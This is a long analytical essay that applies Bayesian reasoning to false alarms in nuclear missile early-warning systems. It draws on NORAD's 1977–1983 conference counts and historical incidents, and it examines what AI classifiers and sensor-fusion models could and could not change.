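An attack is more likely during a crisis than on an average day. Hellman judges that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk of nuclear war over 66 years, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. An alert during that month would have been much more credible than one on a quiet day in the 1990s.

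Suppose a crisis lasts 20 days and carries a 10% chance of attack. Both numbers are assumptions, but the length is realistic. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the main period of tension lasted 13 days and American forces were on heightened alert for 30 days, according to the supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013).

In 1,000 such crises there would be 100 attacks, and the detector in the running example would catch 99. At one false alarm a year, it would also raise about 55 false alarms during those 20,000 days. So about 64% of alerts (99 of 154) would be real, compared with 0.1% at the average attack rate.

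The chance that an alert is real is lower if false alarms become more common too. At five a year, the 1,000 crises would produce about 274 false alarms, and only 27% of alerts would be real. Such an increase is plausible. In a crisis, armed forces move and practise more, and Barrett and his co-authors describe rules under which American officers would have accepted weaker evidence of an attack.

The result also depends on the assumed 10% chance of attack, which someone has to estimate during the crisis. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, argue that forecasting can help governments understand and manage escalation. Forecasting would have to supply estimates of this kind. The next table shows how much the result changes if the chance of attack is closer to Bundy's figure for 1962 or to the lower end of Kennedy's, although Kennedy was speaking of war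 rather than nuclear attack.

| Chance of attack during the 20 days | Chance an alert is real, one false alarm a year | Chance an alert is real, five false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 3% |
| 10% | 64% | 27% |
| 33% | 86% | 55% |

Two advisers in 1962 could have drawn opposite conclusions from the same alert, even if both knew Bayes' theorem and agreed on how good the radar was.

The objection also implies that an attack is less likely than average in quiet times. If attacks average one in 1,000 years and a crisis of this kind carries a 10% chance of one, such crises can happen at most once a century. At that frequency, they account for every attack, and the attack rate on all other days is zero. If they are rarer, the rate on other days is above zero but still below the average. An alert outside a crisis therefore has an even lower chance of being real than the 1 in 1,000 in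 the running example.

Over such a century, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms, nearly all of them outside the crisis. The chance of a real alert would be about 10%, all of it within the 20-day crisis. Officers would therefore see almost every alert when the base rate is low. Training on these ordinary alerts could teach them to expect a false alarm during a crisis, when the base rate is high and alerts matter most.

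### What NORAD counted

The best public figures on false alarms are yearly counts of conferences, from a letter the US Air Force sent to Marsh in 1984.

| Year | Routine missile displays | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
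| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17,796** | **999** | **6** |

There was no attack in those seven years, and no real warning led to a missile attack conference. Officials did hold one as an exercise on 6 October 1977, when President Carter dialled in for a simulated surprise strike, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute at George Washington University that obtains declassified records.

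The conference totals give very different false-alarm rates depending on the type of conference. Missile display conferences on possible threats occurred about 143 times a year, and threat assessment conferences 0.86 times a year. If the attack rate is one in 1,000 years and an attack has a 99% chance of leading to each type of conference, the chance that a conference concerns a real attack is about 1 in 144,000 for a missile display conference and about 1 in 870 for a threat assessment conference. The running example's single false alarm a year is close to NORAD's rate for threat assessment conferences, the middle level.

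### Which of these were false alarms

Marsh counted six false alarms. She defined a false alarm as an event in which sensors detect a launch, the system labels it a threat when none exists, and officers call a threat assessment conference before anyone has confirmed the threat. She excluded routine display conferences because they fitted none of the definitions in use. NORAD's commander called these conferences when a change to the system, such as moving or reconfiguring a sensor, produced odd or conflicting data.

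Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, whose definition Marsh disputed, counted all the missile display conferences on possible threats as false alarms. They used "false alerts" for the threat assessment conferences. In their model, an accidental war starts if officers take so long to resolve an alarm that the country would lose its missiles by waiting any longer, and any of the 999 conferences could in principle have lasted that long. Marsh replied that the model left out the people who decide at each step.

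Part of the disagreement concerns real missiles. NORAD followed and permanently recorded every launch it detected, including Soviet tests that intelligence officers had predicted. An officer checking the satellite would call such a detection correct, since a missile did take off, but an officer asking whether the country was under attack would call the resulting alert false. Either usage works in the formula, as long as the false-alarm rate and the detection probability refer to the same kind of alert. Using the number of one kind of conference to judge another is a mistake.

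That mistake is easy to make with an often-quoted figure of 20,784 "false indications" of missile attack between 1977 and 1984. The figure exceeds NORAD's 17,796 routine displays for 1977–1983 by 2,988, about what one more year would have added. Judging from this arithmetic, it is probably the count of routine displays extended to 1984. If so, most of the supposed indications of attack were the events that Marsh excluded.

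Her own count of six is less certain than it looks. William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, joined several threat assessment calls and wrote notes about them. On 21 June 1978, officers convened a call at 4:42 p.m. and ended it seven minutes later, after NORAD found a computer error in a North Dakota radar's system. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, described it as the third such call that year, but NORAD's table lists two for all of 1978.

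Marsh also wrote that in all six cases the sensor site's display showed no sign of a launch. Two of the calls that Odom described don't fit that pattern. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. Duty officers considered a more serious kind of call, known as NUCFLASH, which NORAD's table doesn't list. They decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing, according to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). The radar had actually tracked a falling space object.

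On 14 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched two missiles from the Kuril Islands, and the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers held a threat assessment conference call, bomber command changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post began to taxi. The call ended five minutes later, when officers determined both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought the officers might have avoided the call but had been prudent to hold it.

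Either NORAD included these two calls among its six and Marsh's description of the six was wrong, or there were more than six calls. Two or three extra calls would raise the average only from 0.86 a year to 1.1 or 1.3, which is the same order of magnitude.

The small number of events is a bigger problem. Even if false alarms came at random at a constant rate, six in seven years would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.9 a year. The rate also doesn't look constant, since all six conferences fell between 1978 and 1980. If the rate had stayed at two a year, the chance of no conferences from 1981 to 1983 would have been about 1 in 400.

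A change in procedure is a likely reason for the drop in threat assessment conferences. Marsh reported that by the time she wrote, if the sensor site had detected nothing, NORAD's commander would probably look for an equipment fault instead of calling such a conference. Missile display conferences, at the level below, kept rising over the same years, from 149 in 1980 to 255 in 1983. The rate of false alarms that reached a threat assessment conference thus depended on the rule for calling one as well as on the equipment. If a contractor had installed new software in 1981, it could have claimed credit for a fall that a change in the rule would have produced anyway.

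### After 1983, and on the Soviet side

Little has become public about later years. In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler still took their American conference counts from 1977 to 1983 and called the public data limited. They assumed that the procedures they were writing about had been in place since about 1975. An analyst who uses one false alarm a year for today's American system is using a rate from Cold War equipment and rules.

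Investigations and declassified papers describe particular incidents in detail, but they can't replace a yearly count. *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) concentrates on two false alerts in June 1980. The National Security Archive has published records of other false alerts, including one on 9 November 1979, when warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America.

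Such records can take decades to become public. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) announced the publication of papers on the October 1979 alarm more than 42 years after it happened. At that pace, papers on a similar alarm in 2010 would appear in the 2050s. Famous incidents are also a poor sample because an alarm that officers dismissed in a minute is less likely to leave a memo.

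The published estimates lack even yearly counts for the Soviet and Russian side, but Barrett and colleagues match two prominent cases to the American levels. They treat a false satellite warning in 1983 as roughly equivalent to a threat assessment conference that went no further. Sunlight on cloud tops had registered as missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Barrett and colleagues treat the second case, in 1995, as equivalent to a missile attack conference. A Norwegian scientific rocket looked at first like a possible American submarine-launched missile, and Russian leaders decided not to retaliate.

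The 1983 alarm is also relevant to the crisis calculation because it came during a tense period. Barrett and colleagues list the early 1980s among the periods when Soviet forces went on heightened alert, especially around the shooting down of a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise in late 1983. The warning was false even though a Soviet officer at that time had reason to assume a higher attack rate than usual.

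Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* counts two incidents on each side since the late 1970s in which a false alarm brought forces close to launching. The two countries have released different amounts of information, so equal counts don't imply equal false-alarm rates. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation suspects that many American incidents remain unknown because the people involved wanted to avoid blame, and it presumes that the Soviet side had as many. The motive is believable, but no Soviet count supports the presumption that the numbers were equal.

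Known incidents still give a rough limit. In the 37 years they considered, Barrett and colleagues identified one false alarm that reached Russia's leaders at the highest level. Taken at face value, that is a rate of 0.027 a year. If attacks come once in 1,000 years and have a 99% chance of producing an alert at that level, such an alert would have about a 3.5% chance of being real. Any similar incident that Moscow has kept secret would lower that chance.

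## Combining sensors and other evidence

The calculations so far have treated an alert as a single yes or no. The best reply to the base-rate argument is that real warnings contain much more information. NORAD's commander has satellite and radar reports, a count of the missiles, their predicted targets, and whatever intelligence officers know about the other side's plans. If these pieces of evidence are independent, together they can overcome even a very low base rate.

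### Why two reports count for so much

Two reports are independent if, for someone who already knew whether there was an attack, one report would give no further clue to the other. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply:

odds after both reports = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the satellite report × likelihood ratio of the radar report

With a decision every ten minutes, one alert in the running example multiplies the odds of an attack by about 52,000, but only to about 1 to 1,000. If a second, independent sensor with the same record raises an alert in the same ten minutes, it multiplies the odds by another 52,000, to about 52 to 1, or a 98% chance of an attack. A single sensor would have to average about 52,000 years between false alarms to provide equally strong evidence.

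The length of the window affects the odds when there are two sensors, but not when there is one. A twenty-minute window gives unrelated false alarms twice as long to coincide, which halves the odds to about 26 to 1. Someone therefore has to decide how close together two alerts must be to count as reports of the same attack.

### Waiting for a double false alarm

Marsh based that limit on flight times. A land-based missile flies for up to 30 minutes, and carrying out a launch order takes at least three. Two false alarms could lead to a mistaken launch only if they overlapped by those three minutes, so the second would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. She assumed that satellites and radars together produced one false alarm a year, at random times. The chance that another false alarm follows within 27 minutes is then 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year:

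27 ÷ 525,600 = 0.000051

At one false alarm a year, a double false alarm would happen about once in 19,500 years. For submarine-launched missiles, whose shorter flight leaves nine minutes instead of 27, it would happen about once in 58,400 years.

In the running example, there would be 1,000 attacks in a million years. If satellites and radars each detect 99% of attacks independently, both would detect 980. There would also be about 51 double false alarms, so 980 of the 1,031 double alerts, or 95%, would be real, compared with 0.1% of single alerts. But about 2% of attacks would fail to produce a double alert, compared with the 1% that a single sensor misses.

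On Marsh's assumptions, 95% is if anything too low. She counted any two false alarms that came close together, including two from radars. If satellites and radars each caused half of the false alarms, only half of the close pairs would involve both, and a double false alarm would happen about once in 39,000 years. The satellite and radar data would also have to roughly match on the missiles' launch points and targets. She concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident if it waited for warnings from both kinds of sensor.

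### Shared causes

That conclusion depends on the false alarms being unrelated. Marsh assumed they were but had no data to test this. In a 1987 analysis summarised by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018), Carter argued that redundant sensors are very unlikely to give false reports on the same day, but that a warning system may defeat itself if its sensors can fail in the same way.

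If 1% of the false alarms in the running example had a cause that affects both satellites and radars, there would be one double false alarm a century. Real attacks would produce a double alert about once in 1,000 years, so about ten double alerts would be false for each real one. The chance that a double alert is real would fall from 95% to about 9%.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Average time between double false alarms | Chance that a double alert is real |
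|---|---|---|
| None | 19,500 years | 95% |
| 0.01% | 6,600 years | 87% |
| 0.1% | 950 years | 48% |
| 1% | 100 years | 9% |
| 10% | 10 years | 1% |

At a 1% share, only about 1 in 200 double false alarms is an unrelated coincidence, so eliminating all such coincidences would hardly change the 9%.

The public record can't show which row is right. Even if none of NORAD's six false alarms affected both kinds of sensor, that would be weak evidence that such alarms are rare. If 39% of false alarms had a cause common to both, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none among six.

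Marsh's description of the warning system gives some reason to expect that errors in different sensors' data will share a cause. If the sensor sites showed no launch in any of the six cases, the faults arose after the data left the sensors. A fault in a command post's computers could corrupt both satellite and radar data. The radars that watched for land-based missiles sent their data only to NORAD, and the other three command posts received NORAD's analysis of it. The satellites and coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles reported directly to all four posts, so officers had separate calculations to compare. Marsh also warned that the system's complexity protected it only against isolated failures and might amplify mistakes when forces went on alert.

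Two sensors can raise a false alarm from a common cause even when both are working correctly. A real rocket gives off heat and reflects radar, so both sensors can detect a test launch, or a scientific rocket like the Norwegian one that alarmed Russia in 1995. Their agreement can establish that the rocket is real, but not that it is part of an attack. In Marsh's account, officers recognised a test launch from its predicted impact point, which was usually in the ocean.

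### One AI model for both feeds

An AI model that reads both the satellite and the radar data can introduce a common cause of error. When a separate program processes each feed, an error in one program affects only one report, but an error in a single neural network that turns both feeds into one probability that an object is a missile affects everything the officer sees.

Suppose reflected sunlight gives the satellite a strong false signal while the radar has a faint, ambiguous return from a piece of debris. A program that used only the radar data might dismiss the debris. A network that also has the satellite data may classify it as a missile, because strong infrared signals and radar returns in its training data usually came from the same missile. The officer's screen could show separate lines for the satellite and the radar, but the radar line would partly repeat the satellite's error.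 An officer who multiplied the two likelihood ratios would count the satellite signal twice.

Chinese research has explored merging several sensors' data into one identification. This reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, and the system can keep working if a sensor fails. But Richter and Tom are concerned that a combined verdict can make it hard to trace a detection back to a particular kind of sensor, and that officers with only minutes to decide may rely on the verdict instead of checking whether two separate systems agree.

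Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders have difficulty telling whether China requires two kinds of sensor to agree. They would take it as a good sign if the combined result were only advisory, or if a separate algorithm assessed the data from each kind of sensor. They found little indication of either in Chinese military writing. That is weak evidence about actual procedures, since engineers can publish papers on combining data while officers follow a stricter, unpublished rule.

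Merging sensor reports is not always dangerous. According to Marsh, the American system in the 1980s tried to merge reports from several satellites into a single message, but radar still had to confirm an attack. A combined model could do better than two separate yes-or-no reports because it can use signals too faint for either sensor to report alone. It could also learn which errors tend to occur together, but it would need many examples of shared false alarms, and very few exist. Using separate programs avoids some of the risk of merging, but two programs trained on the same simulated attacks may still make the same mistakes.

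An article in War on the Rocks proposes a different use of AI, an algorithm that could present evidence that no attack is under way. It would check an alert from perspectives beyond technical analysis. This check would be valuable to the extent that it used information from outside the satellite and radar feeds.

### The size of the attack

The number of missiles is also evidence. Marsh wrote that a massive launch strongly indicates a real attack, while a single missile is harder to interpret. Stanislav Petrov reasoned the same way in 1983 when he judged that five missiles were too few for a real first strike. This went against protocol, according to Task & Purpose.

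His reasoning fits the odds formula. Suppose only 1% of real attacks would begin with five or fewer missiles, but half of all false alarms show so few. The likelihood ratio for an alert showing so few missiles is then 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02, so it cuts the odds of a real attack to a fiftieth of what they would otherwise be. In the earlier example of a 20-day crisis with a 10% chance of attack, an alert had a 64% chance of being real. If it showed five missiles, that chance would fall to about 3.5%. Even for a double alert with a 95% chance of being real, the chance would fall to 28%.

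The inference fails if the enemy might launch a small attack. Petrov was judging the United States, which had a huge arsenal, but a real attack by a country with only a few missiles would be small. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised several American administrations on nuclear weapons, worried most about a single "nihilistic madman" with a nuclear arsenal. Such a leader could launch a weapon for reasons nobody would ever know, as the journalist Annie Jacobsen recounts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An interview with Annie Jacobsen*. A major power might also begin with a small attack. Marsh described how Soviet submarines could fire at Washington, NORAD and the bomber command to paralyse American forces before the main attack arrived.

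If half of all real attacks would begin with five or fewer missiles, the likelihood ratio in the example is 1, and the missile count does not change the probability of an attack. An enemy who knew that officers dismissed small attacks would also have a reason to begin with a small attack.

A large number of reported missiles does not prove that an attack is under way. American screens showed 1,400 missiles during the false alarm of November 1979. The more often a system's own faults produce large numbers, the less a large number should raise the odds of an attack.

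The absence of a report can also be evidence. A radar with a 99% detection probability would miss only 1% of attacks, so if it shows nothing when missiles should already be in view, the odds of an attack fall to about a hundredth of what they were. In the crisis example, the chance that a satellite alert is real would fall from 64% to under 2%. This calculation assumes that the radar is working.

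### Weaker evidence in a crisis

American procedures, by contrast, allowed NORAD to report an attack with high confidence in a crisis even if a sensor had stopped working. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear command scholar Bruce Blair as writing that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (information about whether the Soviet Union was preparing to attack). The commander could report high confidence if any two of the three indicated an attack. In a severe crisis, strategic intelligence would already do so, and a report from one sensor would be enough.

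The rule dropped the second sensor when it could have helped most. In the crisis example, a report from the second kind of sensor would raise the chance of an attack from 64% to about 99%, even if 1% of false alarms have a common cause, because attacks are much more likely in a crisis. But the second report may come too late for the president to act on it.

NORAD also feared that saboteurs might disable a sensor just before an attack. According to Blair, it would therefore treat an unexplained outage during a crisis as a positive indication of attack. Under the two-out-of-three rule, political tension and one broken sensor could then produce a high-confidence warning even though no sensor had detected a missile.

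An outage is much weaker evidence than a detection because outages are common. Barrett and colleagues treat unresolved missile display conferences as one example of an outage, partly because the published rates and durations are similar. NORAD averaged about 143 such conferences a year. Suppose outages are as frequent as these conferences and half of all attacks begin with an outage. In 1,000 crises of 20 days, each with a 10% chance of attack, about 50 outages would come from attacks and about 7,800 from other causes. Only 0.6% of outages would then come from attacks. Officers would quickly explain many of the ordinary outages, but even if they explained nine in ten, only about 6% of the remaining outages would come from attacks.

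Russian procedures may have relaxed in a similar way. Barrett and colleagues cite accounts in which the satellite signal could matter less in a crisis and a missile attack warning could rest on radar data alone. The criteria for identifying targets might then be stricter and the tracking time longer, which would partly make up for the lost confirmation. An attack on key parts of the warning or command system could also count as a first strike.

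### Counting tension twice

The two-out-of-three rule has another flaw. Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior, or base rate. If intelligence officers think war is likely because of a political crisis, that belief belongs in the base rate. Someone who raises the base rate because of the crisis and then treats the same intelligence as a separate report counts it twice.

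Counting a crisis twice can greatly inflate the estimated probability of an attack. A 10% chance of attack over 20 days is equivalent to 1.825 attacks a year, or 1,825 times the rate in the running example. One alert on an average day leaves the odds at 0.00099, so in the crisis they are 0.00099 × 1,825, or about 1.8 to 1, which is the 64% probability given earlier. If an officer then treats the crisis as a second report and multiplies by 1,825 again, the odds rise to about 3,300 to 1. The officer would be 99.97% sure of an attack based on only one sensor and one political situation.

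New intelligence can still count as separate evidence. For example, an intercepted order to prepare missiles for launch would raise the odds of an attack further if the original estimate had not already included it. The intelligence must also be independent of the sensors. If intelligence officers become more worried because they heard about the satellite alert, their worry is not additional evidence of an attack.

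AI could make this mistake harder to notice. The Defense Innovation Unit wants software that would use both intelligence reports and sensor data to produce alerts with confidence scores. If a score already reflected a tense political situation, an officer who raised it because of the tension would count the tension twice. To avoid this, the officer would need to know which base rate the software had used and which reports had gone into the score.

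### Uncertain error rates and unreliable sources

All these calculations use error rates that nobody knows precisely. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck took up this problem in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (1995), where they use Bayesian methods to interpret signals from sensors that can miss an attack or raise a false alarm. They separate uncertainty about whether an attack is under way from uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, which may rest on little evidence. They consider how to handle both within the ordinary rules of probability, and how much the second should affect a decision when the danger is an accidental nuclear attack.

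An officer who is unsure of an error rate can give each possible value its own probability. Suppose the officer thinks it equally likely that 1% of false alarms have a common cause and that none do. A double alert has a 9% chance of being real in the first case and a 95% chance in the second. The overall chance is 16%, well below the simple average of 52%, because a double alert is itself evidence of common causes. Double alerts are about 11 times as frequent if common causes exist, so receiving one raises the probability of common causes from 50% to 91%, and the 9% figure then gets most of the weight.

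*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) applies a similar idea to a series of signals. Its model estimates the state of an unfolding crisis that the analyst can't observe directly, along with the credibility of each source, and updates both estimates with each new signal. If a source loses credibility, the analyst has to reconsider its earlier reports. The model treats sources that depend on one another as a single source. By that rule, a satellite report and a radar report from the same AI model should get one joint likelihood ratio, not two separate ratios multiplied together.

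Blum and Paté-Cornell tested the model on the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Two American listening stations had lost track of the Japanese aircraft carriers, which had stopped using their radios. The researchers treated this silence as a signal. For each half-day, they put the chance of silence at 80% if the carriers were in home waters or far out in the Pacific, and at 50% if the carriers were near most of their possible targets. They also gave one station a 70% chance of working and the other a 90% chance, which leaves a 3% chance that neither was working.

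In a simplified calculation with those figures, twenty half-days of silence, treated as independent signals, would favour home waters over a place near a target by about 12,000 to 1 (1.6 multiplied by itself 20 times). But if both stations were dead, they would hear nothing wherever the carriers were. Allowing for that 3% chance reduces the ratio to about 1.4 to 1, because a single broken link could explain all twenty silences.

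The full model gave an attack on Hawaii a low probability throughout. Even on 6 December, the day before the attack, it estimated a 2.5% chance of one within a week. It still recommended an alert for Hawaii on 2 December, because Blum and Paté-Cornell had treated an attack without warning as 100,000 times as bad as an alert. They chose that ratio with hindsight, and they acknowledge that the recommendation depends heavily on it.

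## What a more accurate model changes

A more accurate model can lower the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't change the formula for the odds that an alert is real. The model's value therefore depends on how many false alarms it can prevent, and many known false alarms did not begin with a misread sensor signal.

### Trading detections against false alarms

Most detectors give each sensor reading a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold prevents some false alarms but misses some attacks. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection probability against the false-positive probability for every possible threshold. For a useless model, the curve is a diagonal line, because an alert is equally likely with or without an attack. For a model that distinguishes well between attacks and other events, the curve climbs almost to 100% detection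 while the false-positive probability is still tiny.

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026), a design study that covers infrared satellites, gives one point on such a curve. The study calculates that a sensor in geostationary orbit, with a false-positive probability of one in a million, would detect an SR-71 99.9% of the time. The signal from the SR-71, a very fast reconnaissance aircraft, would be 7.8 times as strong as the sensor's noise. The table extends that calculation to stricter thresholds, assuming the noise follows a bell curve.

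| False-positive probability | Detection probability | Likelihood ratio of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 1 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 98.6% | 99 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | 92% | 9.2 billion |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 78% | 780 billion |

Moving from the first row of the table to the second multiplies the strength of an alert as evidence by about 99, and the sensor misses only about 1% more of the aircraft. Marsh's claim that a warning system can't reduce one kind of error without increasing the other is true of moving a single model's threshold, as in the table. But a model that discriminates better gives fewer false alarms at the same detection probability.

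A stricter threshold could prevent nearly all the false alarms in the table, but the table covers only those caused by random noise. In the same study, the signal from an intercontinental missile's exhaust is 780,000 times the noise, so a satellite could ignore practically all noise and still detect every such missile. The remaining false alarms come from other bright objects, such as sunlit clouds and peaceful rockets, or from faults that create data about nonexistent missiles, and a stricter threshold won't remove those whose signals are as strong as a real missile's.

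The area under the ROC curve, which researchers often use to summarise it, is a poor guide for very rare events because only the far left of the curve matters. On a chart one metre wide, the running example would lie 0.02 millimetres from the left edge if the system made a decision every ten minutes. Two models could differ a thousandfold in their false alarms at that point and still have almost the same area.

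### How far a hundredfold improvement goes

The yearly formula divides by the false-alarm rate, so each tenfold cut in false alarms multiplies the odds that an alert is real by ten. While false alarms far outnumber detected attacks, the probability that an alert is real also rises about tenfold. Once detected attacks far outnumber false alarms, that probability can rise only slightly, but each cut still makes the probability that an alert is false about ten times smaller.

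Cutting false alarms a hundredfold would leave the running example with one a century, and an alert would then have a 9% chance of being real. False alarms would have to become about ten times rarer again before an alert was as likely to be real as false.

The improvement would still be worth having. Over a 30-year career, an officer would have about a 26% chance of seeing at least one false alarm, instead of seeing about 30. In the earlier example of a 20-day crisis with a 10% chance of attack, the chance that an alert is real would rise from 64% to 99%, as long as the crisis itself did not cause more false alarms.

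### What caused the known false alarms

To achieve a hundredfold improvement, a model must prevent 99% of all false alarms, whatever their cause. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* uses four well-known incidents to show that different parts of a warning system are prone to different errors. The table lists those four, from November 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, and four others.

| Incident | What happened | Cause |
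|---|---|---|
| Greenland, 1960 | A radar detected the rising Moon | Misread signal |
| North Dakota, June 1978 | A radar's computer made an error | Fault behind the sensor |
| US West Coast, October 1979 | A radar tracked a falling space object | Misread signal |
| NORAD, November 1979 | A training tape played on the warning computers | Fault behind the sensor |
| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | The Soviet Union fired missiles near its own Pacific coast | Real launch |
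| NORAD, June 1980 | A computer chip failed | Fault behind the sensor |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | A satellite system took sunlight for missiles | Misread signal |
| Russia, 1995 | Norway launched a scientific rocket | Real launch |

A better classifier could most easily prevent the false alarms caused by misread signals. Astronomers can predict the Moon's position years ahead, so even a simple rule could have excluded it in 1960. A falling object or a patch of sunlit cloud is harder to exclude, but a model could learn how the movement and brightness of each differ from those of a missile.

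The faults are a different problem because no sensor had detected anything for the model to classify. The training tape of November 1979 was designed to look like a large Soviet attack, so a model that examined only the incoming data might well have reported an attack with high confidence, and a more accurate model might have been even more confident.

In the two cases of real launches, a classifier that labeled the object a missile or rocket would have been right, but officers needed to know where it was going and why somebody had launched it.

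Five of the eight incidents were therefore not caused by misread signals. Famous incidents are a poor sample, but the record of NORAD's six threat assessment conferences supports the same conclusion. According to Marsh, the sensor site's display showed no launch in any of the six, so a better classifier at the site would not have prevented any of them. Her description would not hold if the six included the alarms of October 1979 and March 1980. In that case, a better classifier could have prevented the first, and perhaps the second if it also predicted the impact point well.

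### The floor under a perfect classifier

Based on these records, we can reasonably assume, for illustration, that 60% of the false alarms in the running example come from faults or real launches and 40% from misread signals. A perfect classifier, one that never mistakes anything else for a missile, would remove only the 40% that come from misread signals.

| Reduction in misread signals | False alarms per year | Chance that an alert is real |
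|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 1,011 |
| Tenfold | 0.64 | 1 in 647 |
| Hundredfold | 0.604 | 1 in 611 |
| Complete | 0.6 | 1 in 607 |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the first tenfold improvement. After that, even a perfect model would add very little, because the 0.6 false alarms a year that have other causes would remain. A contractor could truthfully claim to have cut misread signals a hundredfold even though the officers using the system saw only 40% fewer false alarms.

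If a share *s* of false alarms has other causes, a perfect classifier can multiply the odds that an alert is real by at most 1 ÷ *s*. If *s* is 60%, the limit is about 1.7. In the running example, a perfect classifier could reach break-even only if no more than about one false alarm in 1,000 had another cause.

In a crisis, too, even a perfect classifier would leave some false alarms. It would raise the chance that an alert is real in the 20-day example from 64% to 75%, whereas reducing false alarms of every kind a hundredfold would raise it to 99%.

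### A model that checks the whole chain

Supporters of AI could reply that, besides classifying sensor signals, a model could monitor the computers and communication lines and compare the command post's screen with the displays at the sensor sites. If the screen shows hundreds of missiles and every site shows none, the most likely explanation is a fault. According to Marsh, this contradiction was present in all six of NORAD's cases, so a model would have had the information needed to catch them.

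A similar check works in nuclear test monitoring, which uses a network of seismic stations to detect underground explosions. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) explains that the automatic software builds an event from the stations that detected a signal and ignores the rest. Because the stations are few and far apart, the software can combine unrelated signals into an event that never happened. Human analysts reject many of these false events, partly because stations that should have recorded a real event recorded nothing. The paper uses the pattern of silent stations as evidence in an automatic classifier.

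The benefit for missile warning could be large. If a perfect classifier removed every misread signal and the cross-check caught 90% of the other false alarms, 0.06 false alarms a year would remain. An alert would then have a 1.6% chance of being real, compared with 0.16% without the cross-check. To reach break-even, the cross-check would have to catch 99.8% of those other false alarms, including the ones caused by real launches, where the sites and the command post would agree.

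Officers already make much of this comparison by telephone. Marsh allowed about two minutes for a missile display conference, including the call to the sensor site. A program could compare the displays in seconds, so an automatic check would mainly save time, unless it also caught faults the officers would have missed.

The program would also need its own connection to the sites. If it had received its data through the faulty chip of 1980, it would have received the same false reports of missiles as everyone else. Silence from a site is also ambiguous during an attack, because the attacker may have cut the line. If the program suppressed every alert that the sites failed to confirm, it would prevent more false alarms but might also suppress a warning of a real attack. The whole system therefore has the same threshold problem.

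Adding software also adds faults. Horowitz and colleagues describe how a software error caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the International Date Line in 2007. They consider error-free software unrealistic except in extremely narrow applications. If a new cross-checking program caused one false alarm in 50 years, that rate alone would be about 20 times the break-even rate in the running example.

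A good model may also make the people who use it less careful. In flight-simulator experiments that Horowitz and colleagues cite, people with very good but imperfect automation tended to make more mistakes. They missed problems that the automation did not flag, and trusted it even when their training suggested that the plane was in danger. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. The crews had final authority over firing, but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars.

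Such trust could cancel an improvement. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD recorded about one threat assessment conference for every 166 missile display conferences on possible threats. If a model made display conferences ten times rarer, but one in 17 of them led to a threat assessment conference, the number of threat assessment conferences would stay about the same. The proportion of display conferences leading to threat assessment conferences would probably rise even if officers remained just as sceptical, since the model would tend to remove the easy cases that they would have dismissed anyway.

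### What the sensors can't show yet

Some false alarms persist because an attack and a harmless event produce the same data. According to Marsh, an intercontinental missile's engines burn for several hundred seconds and bring it to about seven kilometres a second. A rocket launching a satellite into low orbit has to reach nearly eight. Both give off intense heat as they climb through the atmosphere, so their early flight can look much alike, especially if they leave in the same direction.

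No model can distinguish two events while their data are identical. Suppose that a single-missile attack happens once every 1,000 years, and that ten peaceful rockets a year look exactly like one for their first two minutes. During those two minutes, even a flawless model would give each of these launches about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. It could give a more definite answer only after the flight paths diverged.

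American procedures reflected this limit by treating even an announced test like any other launch. In Marsh's timeline, officers recognised the launch as a test by the time a second sensor detected it, five and a half to nine and a half minutes after launch.

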